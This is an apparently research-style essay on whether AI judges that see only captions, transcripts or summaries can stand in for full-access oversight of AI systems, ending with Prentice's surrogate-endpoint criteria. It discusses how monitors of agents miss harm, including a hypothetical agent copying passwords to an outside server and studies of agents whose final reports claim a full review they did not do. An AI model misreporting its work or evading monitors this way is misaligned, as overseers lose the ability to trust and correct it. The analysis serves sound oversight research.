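In most of these studies the captions were *blind*, meaning that the captioner did not know the question. A captioner that knows the question can look for the deciding detail and leave out the rest, which should make the caption shorter and more useful. Two of the studies indicate how large the improvement could be.

Kim and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy with the images and 75.6% with the reference captions. This is close to a best case, because they had selected the memories for which those captions were sufficient. In their published examples, the correct answers also closely follow the wording of the reference captions. Li and colleagues gave their models the figures plus expert-checked statements of the observations each question depended on. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from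 10.6% to 54.8%.

But whoever wrote those statements knew which conclusion they had to support. An overseer doesn't know the conclusion in advance, and would have to get captions from a model given the question but not the conclusion. A question suggests what the picture should contain. Ahmed's team found that, before any special training, ten vision-language models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of blank or wrong images. These models were answering questions rather than writing captions, but captioners are the same kind of model. If an overseer asks a captioner for the colour of the car that hits the cyclist, and the video contains no such car, the captioner may well give a colour anyway.

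Telling a model to decline when the image does not support the question reduces the problem, but it also makes the model fail to answer many more questions about valid images. When Ahmed and colleagues tested such an instruction on one model, the mirage rate fell from 44.7% to 7.0%, while the share of valid-image questions it failed to answer rose from 1.6% to 38.0%.

The danger is greater if the captioner also sees the answer under judgment, since it may then look for details that confirm it. In effect, the captioner judges the answer and the official judge only reads its opinion. It is safer to give the captioner the question without the answer and ask for an open description of the relevant part, with a prompt such as "describe what each person does with the key". But each new question then needs a new caption, which removes most of the saving that Zhang and colleagues got from reusing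 captions, and someone has to keep the original available.

Giving the captioner a general list of topics backfired in CaptionQA. Yang and colleagues prompted models with the categories from which they had built the questions, such as object colour and table structure. The list lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories compared with a plain request for a long caption. GPT-5's score for captions of documents fell from 90.0 to 72.4. The models tended to write a few words under each heading in the list.

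### Having the picture and using it

Comparing a caption-based judge with a full-access judge is informative only if the full-access judge uses the image. Kim and colleagues tested this by breaking each question into the facts it depended on and asking about each fact separately. In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-VL-4B got both the main question and at least one of these facts wrong. In roughly another 30%, it got every fact right but the main question wrong.

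Stronger models had similar trouble. GPT-5-mini answered 70.2% of questions correctly when it had all the necessary evidence, including the images, and 91.6% when reference captions replaced the images. Training can close some of this gap. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 62.4% to 74.2% with the same evidence after training first on reading individual facts and then on answering whole questions.

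An evaluator can also remove one part of the input and see whether the verdicts change. When Pipal and colleagues removed the sound from the BitChute videos, every model's score for detecting hate fell by 0.10 to 0.21. Removing it from the news clips changed the two Gemma models' scores on the seven story features by 0.01 or less. The Gemma models may have ignored the sound, or they may not have needed it, because news clips often repeat the same information in speech, headlines and footage. To tell which, an evaluator needs cases that can't be judged correctly without the removed part.

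A stricter test for a judge that sees images is to swap in the wrong image. If its verdicts barely change on cases that depend on the picture, the judge is working from the question and the answer, which makes it a restricted judge in practice. It would then agree closely with a caption-based judge even if the captions were useless. This can happen more easily than one might expect, since at least one of five models still answered 17.5% of Ahmed and colleagues' open-ended questions correctly with the images removed.

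### Which questions captions could answer

The cleanest evidence on this comes from the models in the nine-way comparison, which each labelled the clips twice, once directly from frames and audio and once from their own description of them. The averages below come from the scores that Pipal and colleagues report for each model.

| What the model had to decide | Average score from its own description | Average score from frames and audio | Models that did better from the description |
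|---|---|---|---|
| What a news story is about (seven features) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2 of 6 |
| Visual set-up and music | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0 of 6 |
| Whether a video is hateful | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1 of 6 |
| Whether a video targets Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1 of 6 |
| Whether a line is sarcastic | 0.58 | 0.53 | 5 of 6 |

Using descriptions lowered scores only slightly for detecting hate and identifying whom a video targets. On news stories, the two Gemma models improved by 0.03 and 0.05 while Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 0.71 to 0.49, a difference the average obscures. Descriptions did worst on visual set-up (for instance, whether a journalist is in view) and music, which a general description can easily leave out. They did better on sarcasm, perhaps because writing a description first made the models think about how a line was delivered. But half of the clips are sarcastic and the scores are not far above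 chance, so neither method is reliable for this task.

CaptionQA shows a similar difference between kinds of image. Replacing the image with a caption lowered GPT-5's score by 5.0 points on product pages, 6.7 on documents, 11.3 on everyday photographs and 13.8 on robotics scenes, many of them from robots or head-worn cameras. The robotics scenes had the largest drop for all seven models compared, up to 41.8 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

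Captions worked best for questions about the type or main subject of an image, or about content that was already mostly text. They were much less reliable for positions, small objects, the state of something (such as whether a date is crossed out) and anything a captioner would not normally mention. A caption may be enough to check whether a shopping assistant described the right product, but the judge should have the video frames to check whether a robot put a cup on the shelf or on its edge.

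## Transcripts in place of speech

A transcript usually gets most of a recording's words right, but it can still mislead a judge. Speech recognition gets some words wrong, and it discards anything its output format can't represent, such as tone, emphasis, pauses, the speaker's identity and background sound.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) used staged phone calls to measure how much Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, discards. In 36 of the calls, a second person could be heard, for example coaching the caller, and Whisper dropped that voice from 35 of the transcripts. It also dropped 11 of 13 background sounds. In 150 calls where the important cue was how the words were spoken, or by whom, Whisper removed all the added filler words and repetitions.

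An evaluator can test whether transcription errors affect a judge's verdicts by comparing its verdicts on an exact transcript and an automatic transcript of the same recording. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing tone and other features of delivery, because even an exact transcript omits them. To measure that, the evaluator needs recordings with the same words but different deliveries and different correct verdicts, the audio equivalent of the two videos of the key.

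### Small transcription errors can matter a lot

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested how well AI judges detect unsafe content in spoken conversations. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to include a threat, a deception or some other harm, at five levels of severity. A speech synthesizer voiced the new turns. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each differing from a harmless one in a single turn. In a sample, people who had both the audio and the text recognized 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones.

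The judges scored each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. Six could accept audio, and Ivry and Watanabe gave them the transcript, the audio or both. A seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, could only read. One measure was how far the average score fell between harmless and unsafe dialogues, at whichever severity level the fall was smallest. The other was the share of pairs of severity levels that the average scores put in the right order. (Ivry and Watanabe call these sensitivity and specificity, but neither is the usual rate of that name.)

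Given exact transcripts, Llama, the text-only judge, separated safe from unsafe dialogues most clearly. Its smallest drop in score from safe to unsafe dialogues was 0.457, while the three audio judges in the same comparison reached at most 0.280, even with each in its best format. Llama also ordered the severity levels best, scoring 0.941, though one audio model came close when it read transcripts.

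This result favors text because GPT-4o had written the harm into the words, so an exact transcript contained most of what a judge needed. That may not be true elsewhere. A judge that uses more of the scale also tends to show a larger fall, which may partly explain why Llama's was larger.

Llama lost most of its lead when given Whisper's transcripts instead. Its smallest fall shrank to 0.282 with the larger of two Whisper models and 0.288 with the smaller, even though their word error rates on the unsafe turns were only about 2% and about 5%, respectively. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the harm depends on a few words, so a single error can remove the evidence. The smaller model made more than twice as many errors but did not reduce Llama's smallest fall any further, which suggests that an average error rate is a poor guide to whether a transcript keeps the important words.

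The same change of transcript can harm one judge and help another. Gemini 2.5 Flash put every pair of severity levels in the right order from exact transcripts, but its score fell from 1 to 0.4 with the larger Whisper model's transcripts. Giving it the audio as well raised the score to 0.8. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 0.4 with exact transcripts to 0.9 with Whisper's. Transcription errors are unlikely to have added information about harm, so Qwen's improvement probably comes from how it handles the text, or from chance, since five severity levels give only ten pairs to order. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a more accurate transcript will produce better verdicts, and should test the judge on the transcripts it will receive.

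In seven of the eight harm categories, judges given both audio and transcript ranked severity better than judges given only the transcript, including for hate (about 0.71 against 0.54) and deception (0.76 against 0.61).

### Writing the sounds into the transcript

An overseer can keep a text-only judge and add some of the information missing from a transcript with marks such as "[laughs]". *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such annotated transcripts as part of a comparison of voice assistants. The assistants held 270 spoken conversations that tested their grasp of meaning, vocal cues such as emotion, or background sound. People rated the assistants from the recordings, and AI judges rated them from either the recordings or automatic transcripts with added marks.

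On the items about vocal cues, Claude Sonnet 4 read the annotated transcripts and ranked the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro listened to the recordings, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, with a correlation of 0.04. Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges are reliable on nonverbal cues only when the cues are written down.

Those two figures come from different judges, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the marks. Gemini judged both the audio and the annotated transcripts, which allows a fairer comparison. Du and colleagues publish head-to-head ratings for ten assistants and a human speaker. On vocal cues, the rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and those of human judges was about 0.6 when Gemini read the transcripts and 0.3 when it listened. Reading still agreed better with the human judges, but by a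 much smaller margin, and with eleven speakers the difference could easily be partly luck.

It also matters that people wrote the marks for the users' side of the conversations before any recording existed. Two annotators added the marks to written dialogues, and a third settled disagreements. Speakers then recorded the lines with the marked emotions, and reviewers rejected recordings that did not convey them. The marks were therefore almost guaranteed to be correct. An overseer with real recordings has no script to copy the marks from, so a person or a machine has to listen and write them.

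Tone marks on the assistant's own replies are a bigger problem, because whoever writes "[warmly]" has already judged whether the assistant sounded kind. A captioner that has seen the answer poses a similar problem.

Audio models have improved since 2025, but the evidence on whether they have closed this gap is mixed. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) used an AI judge that listens to speech, and the judge's rankings of systems correlated with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. But *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found that audio judges were on average 32 percentage points behind people when comparing pairs of clips for style, speed, emphasis, age and gender, and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie. Both results can be true. The judges and tasks differed, and even the same judge can rank systems well while getting many individual clips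 wrong.

### The same words, spoken differently

A judge given audio may still decide from the words alone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests for this by holding the words fixed. The researchers synthesized 189 neutrally worded sentences in two emotions each, such as anger and sadness. For each sentence, they also prepared two spoken replies, one suited to each emotion. The judge heard one version of the sentence and chose between the replies. A judge using only the transcript would see the same text for both versions, so if it chose the same reply each time, it would be right exactly half the time.

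Most of the eleven audio judges did little better than that. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, chose correctly 65.3% of the time when prompted to attend to emotion and tone, and 55.2% without that instruction. Five human annotators scored between 62% and 100%, so some people found the task hard too.

When Gemini 3 Pro was given recordings of both versions of a sentence and had to match them to the two replies, its accuracy rose to 91.0%, so it could evidently distinguish them. But in practice a judge gets only one recording, and an evaluator who tested it only on this matching task would greatly overestimate its reliability.

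Miller and colleagues also separated perceiving a cue from acting on it. They asked each judge to name the speaker's emotion, and separately to choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. Gemini 3 Pro still failed the full task on 26% of the items where it had passed both tests. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion. A better microphone or a more detailed annotation might help GPT-4o, but Gemini mostly fails to act on emotions it can already recognize.

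Longer conversations were harder still to judge. The user became frustrated at different points in the same exchange, and the right reply depended on which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. Human annotators scored 88–92%, but no AI judge that heard a single version scored above 54.5%.

Mangla's benchmark, *VoxParity*, applies the same idea to voice agents that take actions. It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, such as banking and emergency services. In one, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected on Friday. If a medical monitor is beeping in the background, the rules require the agent to put the disconnection on hold. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked what they heard, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway.

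In 130 of the scenarios, the correct action changes with the sound, so no system working from one exact transcript can be right on both versions. Mangla also ran a pipeline in which a language model read Whisper's transcripts. The pipeline got both versions right in 5% of scenarios, and only because Whisper sometimes transcribed the two recordings differently. The best audio system, gemini-3.7-flash, got both right in 35%.

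When the systems erred, they mostly did what the words suggested. Across all 28 audio systems, agents carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls that needed a protective response and took unnecessary protective action on 12% of ordinary calls. For the pipeline that read only transcripts, the rates were 58% and 15%. The systems were acting as agents, but a judge would need the same information to tell whether they acted correctly. A judge that also followed the words would approve the disconnection, so its errors would mostly be failures to catch harm.

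Written instructions about emotion seem to make a large difference. On emotional calls, the four leading systems beat the reading pipeline by 0.33 points, out of a possible 1, when the scenario's policy stated how the caller's emotion should change the action, but had no detectable advantage when it didn't. The two groups of scenarios differ in other ways, but adding the missing rule also improved both models Mangla tried it on. If an overseer's verdicts should depend on tone, it would help to tell the judge how tone should affect them.

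### Marks that nobody checked

*VoxParity* gives a better idea than *MTalk-Bench* of how annotated transcripts might work without a script. On calls with an important audible cue, the pipeline that used plain Whisper transcripts scored 0.34. Switching to a transcriber that automatically tags emotions and sounds barely helped, with an effect of about 0.06.

Mangla then gave the pipeline's language model an exact transcript and a sentence describing the relevant voice or sound and its strength. Its score rose to 0.76, while no unaided audio system scored above 0.57. A judge given text can therefore do much better than one given audio, even when the deciding evidence is in the sound. But the descriptions came from the specification used to produce the audio, so they were always accurate and named the cue that mattered. Mangla treats the result as an upper bound.

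Audio models do not yet write such descriptions reliably. When gemini-3.7-flash had to describe the caller before acting, its score rose by only 0.03. On the emotional calls where it wrongly followed the words, its notes usually played the emotion down. One described an abusive tirade as "frustrated" but "civil". Mangla counted 30 notes that understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state. For 22 of them, the same model had picked the right description from a list. Asking a model to choose from a list and then rate the intensity might therefore produce better annotations than asking for a free description.

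Only people who have heard the recording can check such marks. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, had annotators check an AI judge's verdicts using the text the judge had seen. They agreed with the judge 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This agreement is good evidence that the judge read the text competently, but, like the caption ratings from students who hadn't seen the videos, it can't reveal gaps or errors in the text itself.

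### Choosing between a transcript, marks and a listener

A plain transcript is enough when the verdict depends on what someone said, such as whether an assistant quoted the right price or gave dangerous instructions. The overseer still has to check the words that determine the verdict, especially names, numbers and negations, because an error in one of them can reverse the verdict while barely changing the overall error rate.

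An annotated transcript can be enough when the deciding cue is easy to name, such as laughter, sobbing, an alarm or a second voice. The annotator should listen without knowing which verdict is at stake, and should record both the cue and its strength. The judge's instructions should then specify what follows from them.

Neither kind of transcript is safe when the verdict depends on something listeners can't reliably put into words, or when the mark would itself be the verdict, as when the question is whether an apology sounded sincere. An audio model isn't dependable either, since the best judge in Miller and colleagues' single-sentence test was wrong about a third of the time. A person should listen to these cases until an audio judge passes similar tests on the overseer's own type of recording.

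## Summaries in place of long records

A busy AI agent can leave records longer than anyone has time to read, so its overseers often work from summaries. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer, and the company needed a way to monitor it. A single interaction may not show whether a user who asks Claude to click a button is testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes the company's solution.

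### How hierarchical summarization works

A model first summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction's text and images can total hundreds of thousands of tokens, while its summary is a few hundred tokens long. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.

A model then reads up to several hundred of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. It describes the user's different activities, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

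The summarizer's instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier to an interaction or to a user's overall activity. It can flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives.

The tiers determine which usage summaries people review. If a reviewer agrees that a summary suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

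Every model or reviewer after the first step is a restricted judge until someone opens an original. The model that writes the usage summary receives no screenshots, and the reviewer starts from a summary of summaries.

### What 96% and 98% establish

Anthropic staff compared interaction summaries with the originals, which came from real use and from internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse the system). They rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete, choosing from "yes", "mostly", "partially" and "no". They rated 96% of the summaries at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete, which Sumers and colleagues treat as good enough for a decision about harm.

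These are averages over what the team calls a diversified sample and, like overall agreement, they may reveal little about the harmful cases. Let C be the share of all summaries that are complete and π the share of the sample that is harmful. In the worst case, every incomplete summary belongs to a harmful interaction, so

$$\text{completeness among harmful cases} \ge 1 - \frac{1 - C}{\pi}$$

With C at 98%, completeness among harmful cases is at least 96% if half the sample is harmful. It could be as low as 80% if a tenth is harmful, and zero if a fiftieth is. The red-team cases probably made harm common enough to rule out zero, but Anthropic published no separate figure for harmful cases.

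Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) summarizes conversations and groups similar ones. To protect users' privacy, it shows analysts a description of each group instead of the conversations. Staff checked the summaries of 200 conversations, half of them random and half with a last turn that an automated safety tool had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. When a summary of a long conversation left out some requests, it usually kept the more harmful ones.

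This suggests that models tend to keep obvious harm in summaries. But an automated tool had already recognized these cases, so the result is weak evidence about harm that is harder to spot. With only 100 flagged conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. On synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% of ordinary ones in the right category but only 84% of concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of that drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test data worse.

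### One harmful interaction among 300

Usage summaries are harder to validate because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice but gave no accuracy figure, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, and in one of them Claude copies a customer's passwords to an outside server. The first round of summarizing turns 30 million tokens into 300 summaries of 300 tokens, or 90,000 in total. If the usage summary is 1,000 tokens long, it has room for about three tokens per interaction. It can't describe them all, so the theft will appear only if the summarizing model singles it out.

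Suppose the interaction summary records the theft 98% of the time. When it does, the usage summary mentions the theft 85% of the time, and when both do, the classifier and reviewer recognize it 90% of the time. The chance of catching the theft is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 75%. If the interaction summary records the theft only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 61%.

The wording of the first summary also matters. "Transferred configuration files to a backup server" mentions the theft but gives the second model no reason to single it out. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had models summarize transcripts in which an agent takes a dangerous action that nobody requested. They graded whether each summary mentioned the action and whether it presented the action as suspicious. Training a model to classify similar transcripts with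 a single-token answer improved its summaries on both measures, even though the training included no summaries.

If the model also assigns a harm tier to each interaction, the overseer can send the worst ones straight to a reviewer without a second round of compression. A single event such as the theft can then be lost only in the first round.

### Patterns that single cases don't show

Compression is much less likely to hide behaviour that repeats. If 200 of the 300 interactions are clicks on the same advertisement, and each summary records the click 90% of the time, about 180 summaries still mention it. The usage summary is therefore very unlikely to omit the pattern, whereas a judge that sees one interaction at a time might pass every click.

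Clio found a real case of this kind, in which many accounts were sending Claude requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. Clio's groups of conversations also exposed gaps in Anthropic's other safety classifiers, which often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

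Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an outside test in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They found that AI monitors recognized harmful computer use with an average accuracy of 77%, and that hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%. The test suited the method because the user's request was malicious from the start and most runs took at most ten steps, so the summarizer did not have to find one bad moment in a long and otherwise innocent record.

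### What summaries leave out and what they add

Many of the most detailed measurements come from medicine, where hospitals use language models to summarize patient records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool that used an early version of GPT-4. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. In one of those five cases, a note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, but the summary called it moderate.

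Newer models still leave out a lot. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used records of 5,000 hospital stays to train a program that predicts which sentences a clinician would cover in a summary. They then used it to list likely omissions from summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 stays, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. The count would be lower if both had to agree, but it could also have missed omissions ranked below the top ten, which the clinicians never saw.

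Omissions sometimes outnumber inventions by a smaller margin. In Lin and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions. Reviewers counted 15 cases in which GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage, for example with "headache". An overseer who gets summaries of redacted records should look out for this. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found unsupported claims to be the worst of six problems in summaries of clinical trials, although only one person scored them.

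Summaries can also make a claim broader than the evidence supports. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They found that three of the models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and that the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in model-written summaries as in human-written ones. The equivalent in a summary of an agent's record would be "the agent tested its changes" when the agent had tested only one of five changes.

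Human summaries have faults too. Clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* rated the AI's summary higher than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission.

Automated methods detect omissions poorly. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with a particular fact included in one summary and missing from the other. The best existing method they tried, which checks whether the summary implies the fact, scored 0.64 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own method alters the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model. It scored 0.76 to 0.83, but only 0.59 to 0.62 after a correction for its sensitivity to harmless rewording. Someone also has to specify which fact to check.

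### Summaries of summaries

When an agent's history on a long task outgrows what the model can read at once, a model replaces it with a summary. This may happen many times, with each new summary written from the previous one and whatever has happened since. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested models on repeated rewriting, mainly by having them translate a text back and forth, and found that distortion often grew with the number of rewrites. Restrictive instructions and less random output reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

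Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found that agents' summaries also gain new errors at each round. They examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries and found that 17.9% had no support in either the previous summary or the outputs the agent had received. The figure was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open tasks. These are upper bounds, since entries that only restated the user's request, for example, counted as unsupported. Each new summary had about four unsupported decisions and tasks. Only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, so most were new each time, and checking a single summary would not have solved the problem.

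In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by carrying out something in a summary. One user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the task as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. An overseer who read only that summary would have thought the agent had done the task correctly.

### Comparing verdicts from summaries and full records

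In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries change verdicts. Two models rated 597 quarterly reports and earnings calls from large US companies as bearish, neutral or bullish, first from the full text and then from summaries about 4% as long. The verdict changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. When the models reread the originals, the verdict changed for 7.0% and 5.7%, so random variation explains only a small part of the changes seen with summaries.

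The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict. This restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Summaries by two different models led to different verdicts on about a quarter of the documents.

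A summary that changes a verdict can also improve it. Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, where forecasts can be checked against actual returns without relying on a judge. Forecasts based on ordinary summaries were worse than those based on the full documents. But when an AI agent compared several summaries with the source and chose the best-supported one, the forecasts' correlation with actual returns was 8.3% higher than with the full documents. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit on tasks that required a model to track changing information over 100 turns. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns with the full history, but held up with a verified summary of the current state.

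An agent's final reply is often the shortest account of its run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to that of a correct run, for instance because the agent had paid the right refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs.

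The instructions changed along with the model's access. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on these faulty runs than on the matching correct ones. The gap was 100 points when the model had to check each step.

Real agents' closing reports cover little of their work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that the reports from 5,851 coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions were probably trivial, such as opening a file, but coverage was no better in sessions that later needed human correction. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59–96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's final report claimed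 a full review or did not disclose the gap.

### Summaries written for another purpose

What counts as an omission depends on what the reader needs to know. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that tools that write up medical consultations most often left out social context, normal findings and symptoms the patient reported. A doctor choosing a treatment may not need to read that the patient's blood pressure was normal, but an auditor checking whether anyone measured it would need that evidence. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some of the omissions they found occurred because the same fixed prompt was used for both emergency and primary care physicians.

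The purpose also determines what a reader can infer when a summary doesn't mention something. Suppose an event occurs in a share π of cases, and the summary mentions it with probability m if it occurred and never otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{1-\pi m}$$

Let π be 1%. If the summarizer was told to look for the event and m is 95%, a summary that doesn't mention it lowers the probability to 0.05%. If the summary was written for another purpose and m is 10%, the probability is still 0.9%. Anthropic's summaries may therefore be good evidence that a user did not commit fraud, but weak evidence that Claude gave the user correct tax advice.

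Better instructions can improve a summary without making it longer. When Lee and colleagues told the summarizer to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, the share of changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for quarterly reports. For earnings calls, where the ordinary summaries had lost less context, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%.

### What a link to the original changes

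A citation lets the reviewer open the original and judge that interaction with full access, so the summary only has to lead the reviewer to the right place.

Citing the original interactions is a good defence against invented harms, and it matters more as records grow. If one in 200 summaries of harmless interactions includes an invented harm, a user with 300 harmless interactions has a 78% chance of being falsely accused at least once. A reviewer with a citation can open the interaction and dismiss the accusation.

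Citations help much less with omissions, because a summary can't cite what it leaves out. Anthropic's reviewers open the originals, including the randomly chosen ones, only after a usage summary has raised a concern, so the procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed harm. Anthropic also used the reviewers' judgments to measure how well its usage-level classifications worked, so that measurement could also leave out harm that never appeared in a usage summary.

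Finding omissions requires checking whether each important passage in the original appears in the summary. Lin and colleagues' program does this for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Min and Chen check summary entries against the original and delete those that have no source, which raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. An overseer concerned about both omissions and unsupported entries needs both checks. Automated checks also need validation, because *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges of summaries systematically marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

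Some evidence suggests that links from a summary to its source help people. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries for heart failure patients that answered a fixed set of clinical questions and linked key details to the source notes. In a pilot study, physicians often reviewed records faster with these summaries, without losing accuracy. The summaries also had a clear purpose, so the links may not account for all of the improvement.

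Results for people overseeing agents are less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who saw an agent's steps with summaries in between missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An overseer should record which originals the reviewers open, because their confidence isn't evidence that they checked them.

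## Prentice's criteria for a valid substitute

An overseer still has to decide how much a restricted judge can disagree with one that has full access before ruling it out. Medical researchers faced an equivalent question, and often accepted a surrogate endpoint if it correlated closely enough with the true one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter rule based on the purpose of a surrogate, which is to compare treatments.

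Prentice defines a surrogate as a measure for which a test of no treatment effect is also a valid test of no treatment effect on the true endpoint. For a restricted judge, the treatments are AI systems, and two systems must differ under the judge if and only if they truly differ in quality. The definition doesn't require the surrogate to predict the size of the difference, because Prentice wanted a rule people could apply.

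Whether a measure is a valid substitute depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice expected that blood pressure might be valid for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a caption judge might be valid for comparing two video models that differ in general knowledge, but not for comparing either with a third model newly trained to read gestures.

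### The criteria in words and symbols

Prentice turned the definition into conditions that researchers can check against data. The original conditions cover endpoints such as time until death. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for yes-or-no outcomes, which suits pass-or-fail verdicts. As before, Z is the system that produced a case, S is the restricted verdict, and T is the true endpoint, here the full-access verdict. For both verdicts, 1 means a pass.

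The central condition is that T is independent of Z given S:

$$P(T=1 \mid S, Z) = P(T=1 \mid S)$$

Among cases with the same restricted verdict, the expected full-access verdict must not depend on which system produced the case. *Capture condition* is a convenient name for this requirement, because Prentice wrote of a surrogate that "captures" the treatment's effect.

The surrogate must also carry some information about the true endpoint, which a judge that tossed a coin would not:

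$$P(T=1 \mid S) \ne P(T=1)$$

Finally, a treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out. Suppose a judge gives grades from 1 to 5, and a new system turns some 3s into 5s and others into 1s. The grades now differ between the systems, but the true pass rate may not have moved. Prentice excludes such cases by requiring that a change in S also change the average of T:

$$P(T=1 \mid Z) \ne P(T=1)$$

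With pass-or-fail verdicts, this cancellation can't happen if the other two conditions hold.

A line of algebra shows why the capture condition matters most:

$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\,P(S=s \mid Z)$$

The true pass rate depends on the system, Z, through both factors. The capture condition removes Z from the first factor. If the restricted verdicts have the same distribution for both systems, the second factor doesn't depend on Z either, so the true pass rates must be equal.

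### Two systems with the same score

Suppose systems A and B each produce 1,000 cases, and a caption judge passes 80% of each system's cases. A review with full access confirms 95% of A's passes and 80% of B's, and overturns 10% of each system's fails.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Caption judge passes | 800 | 800 |
| Passes that full access confirms | 760 | 640 |
| Caption judge fails | 200 | 200 |
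| Fails that full access overturns | 20 | 20 |
| True passes | 780 | 660 |

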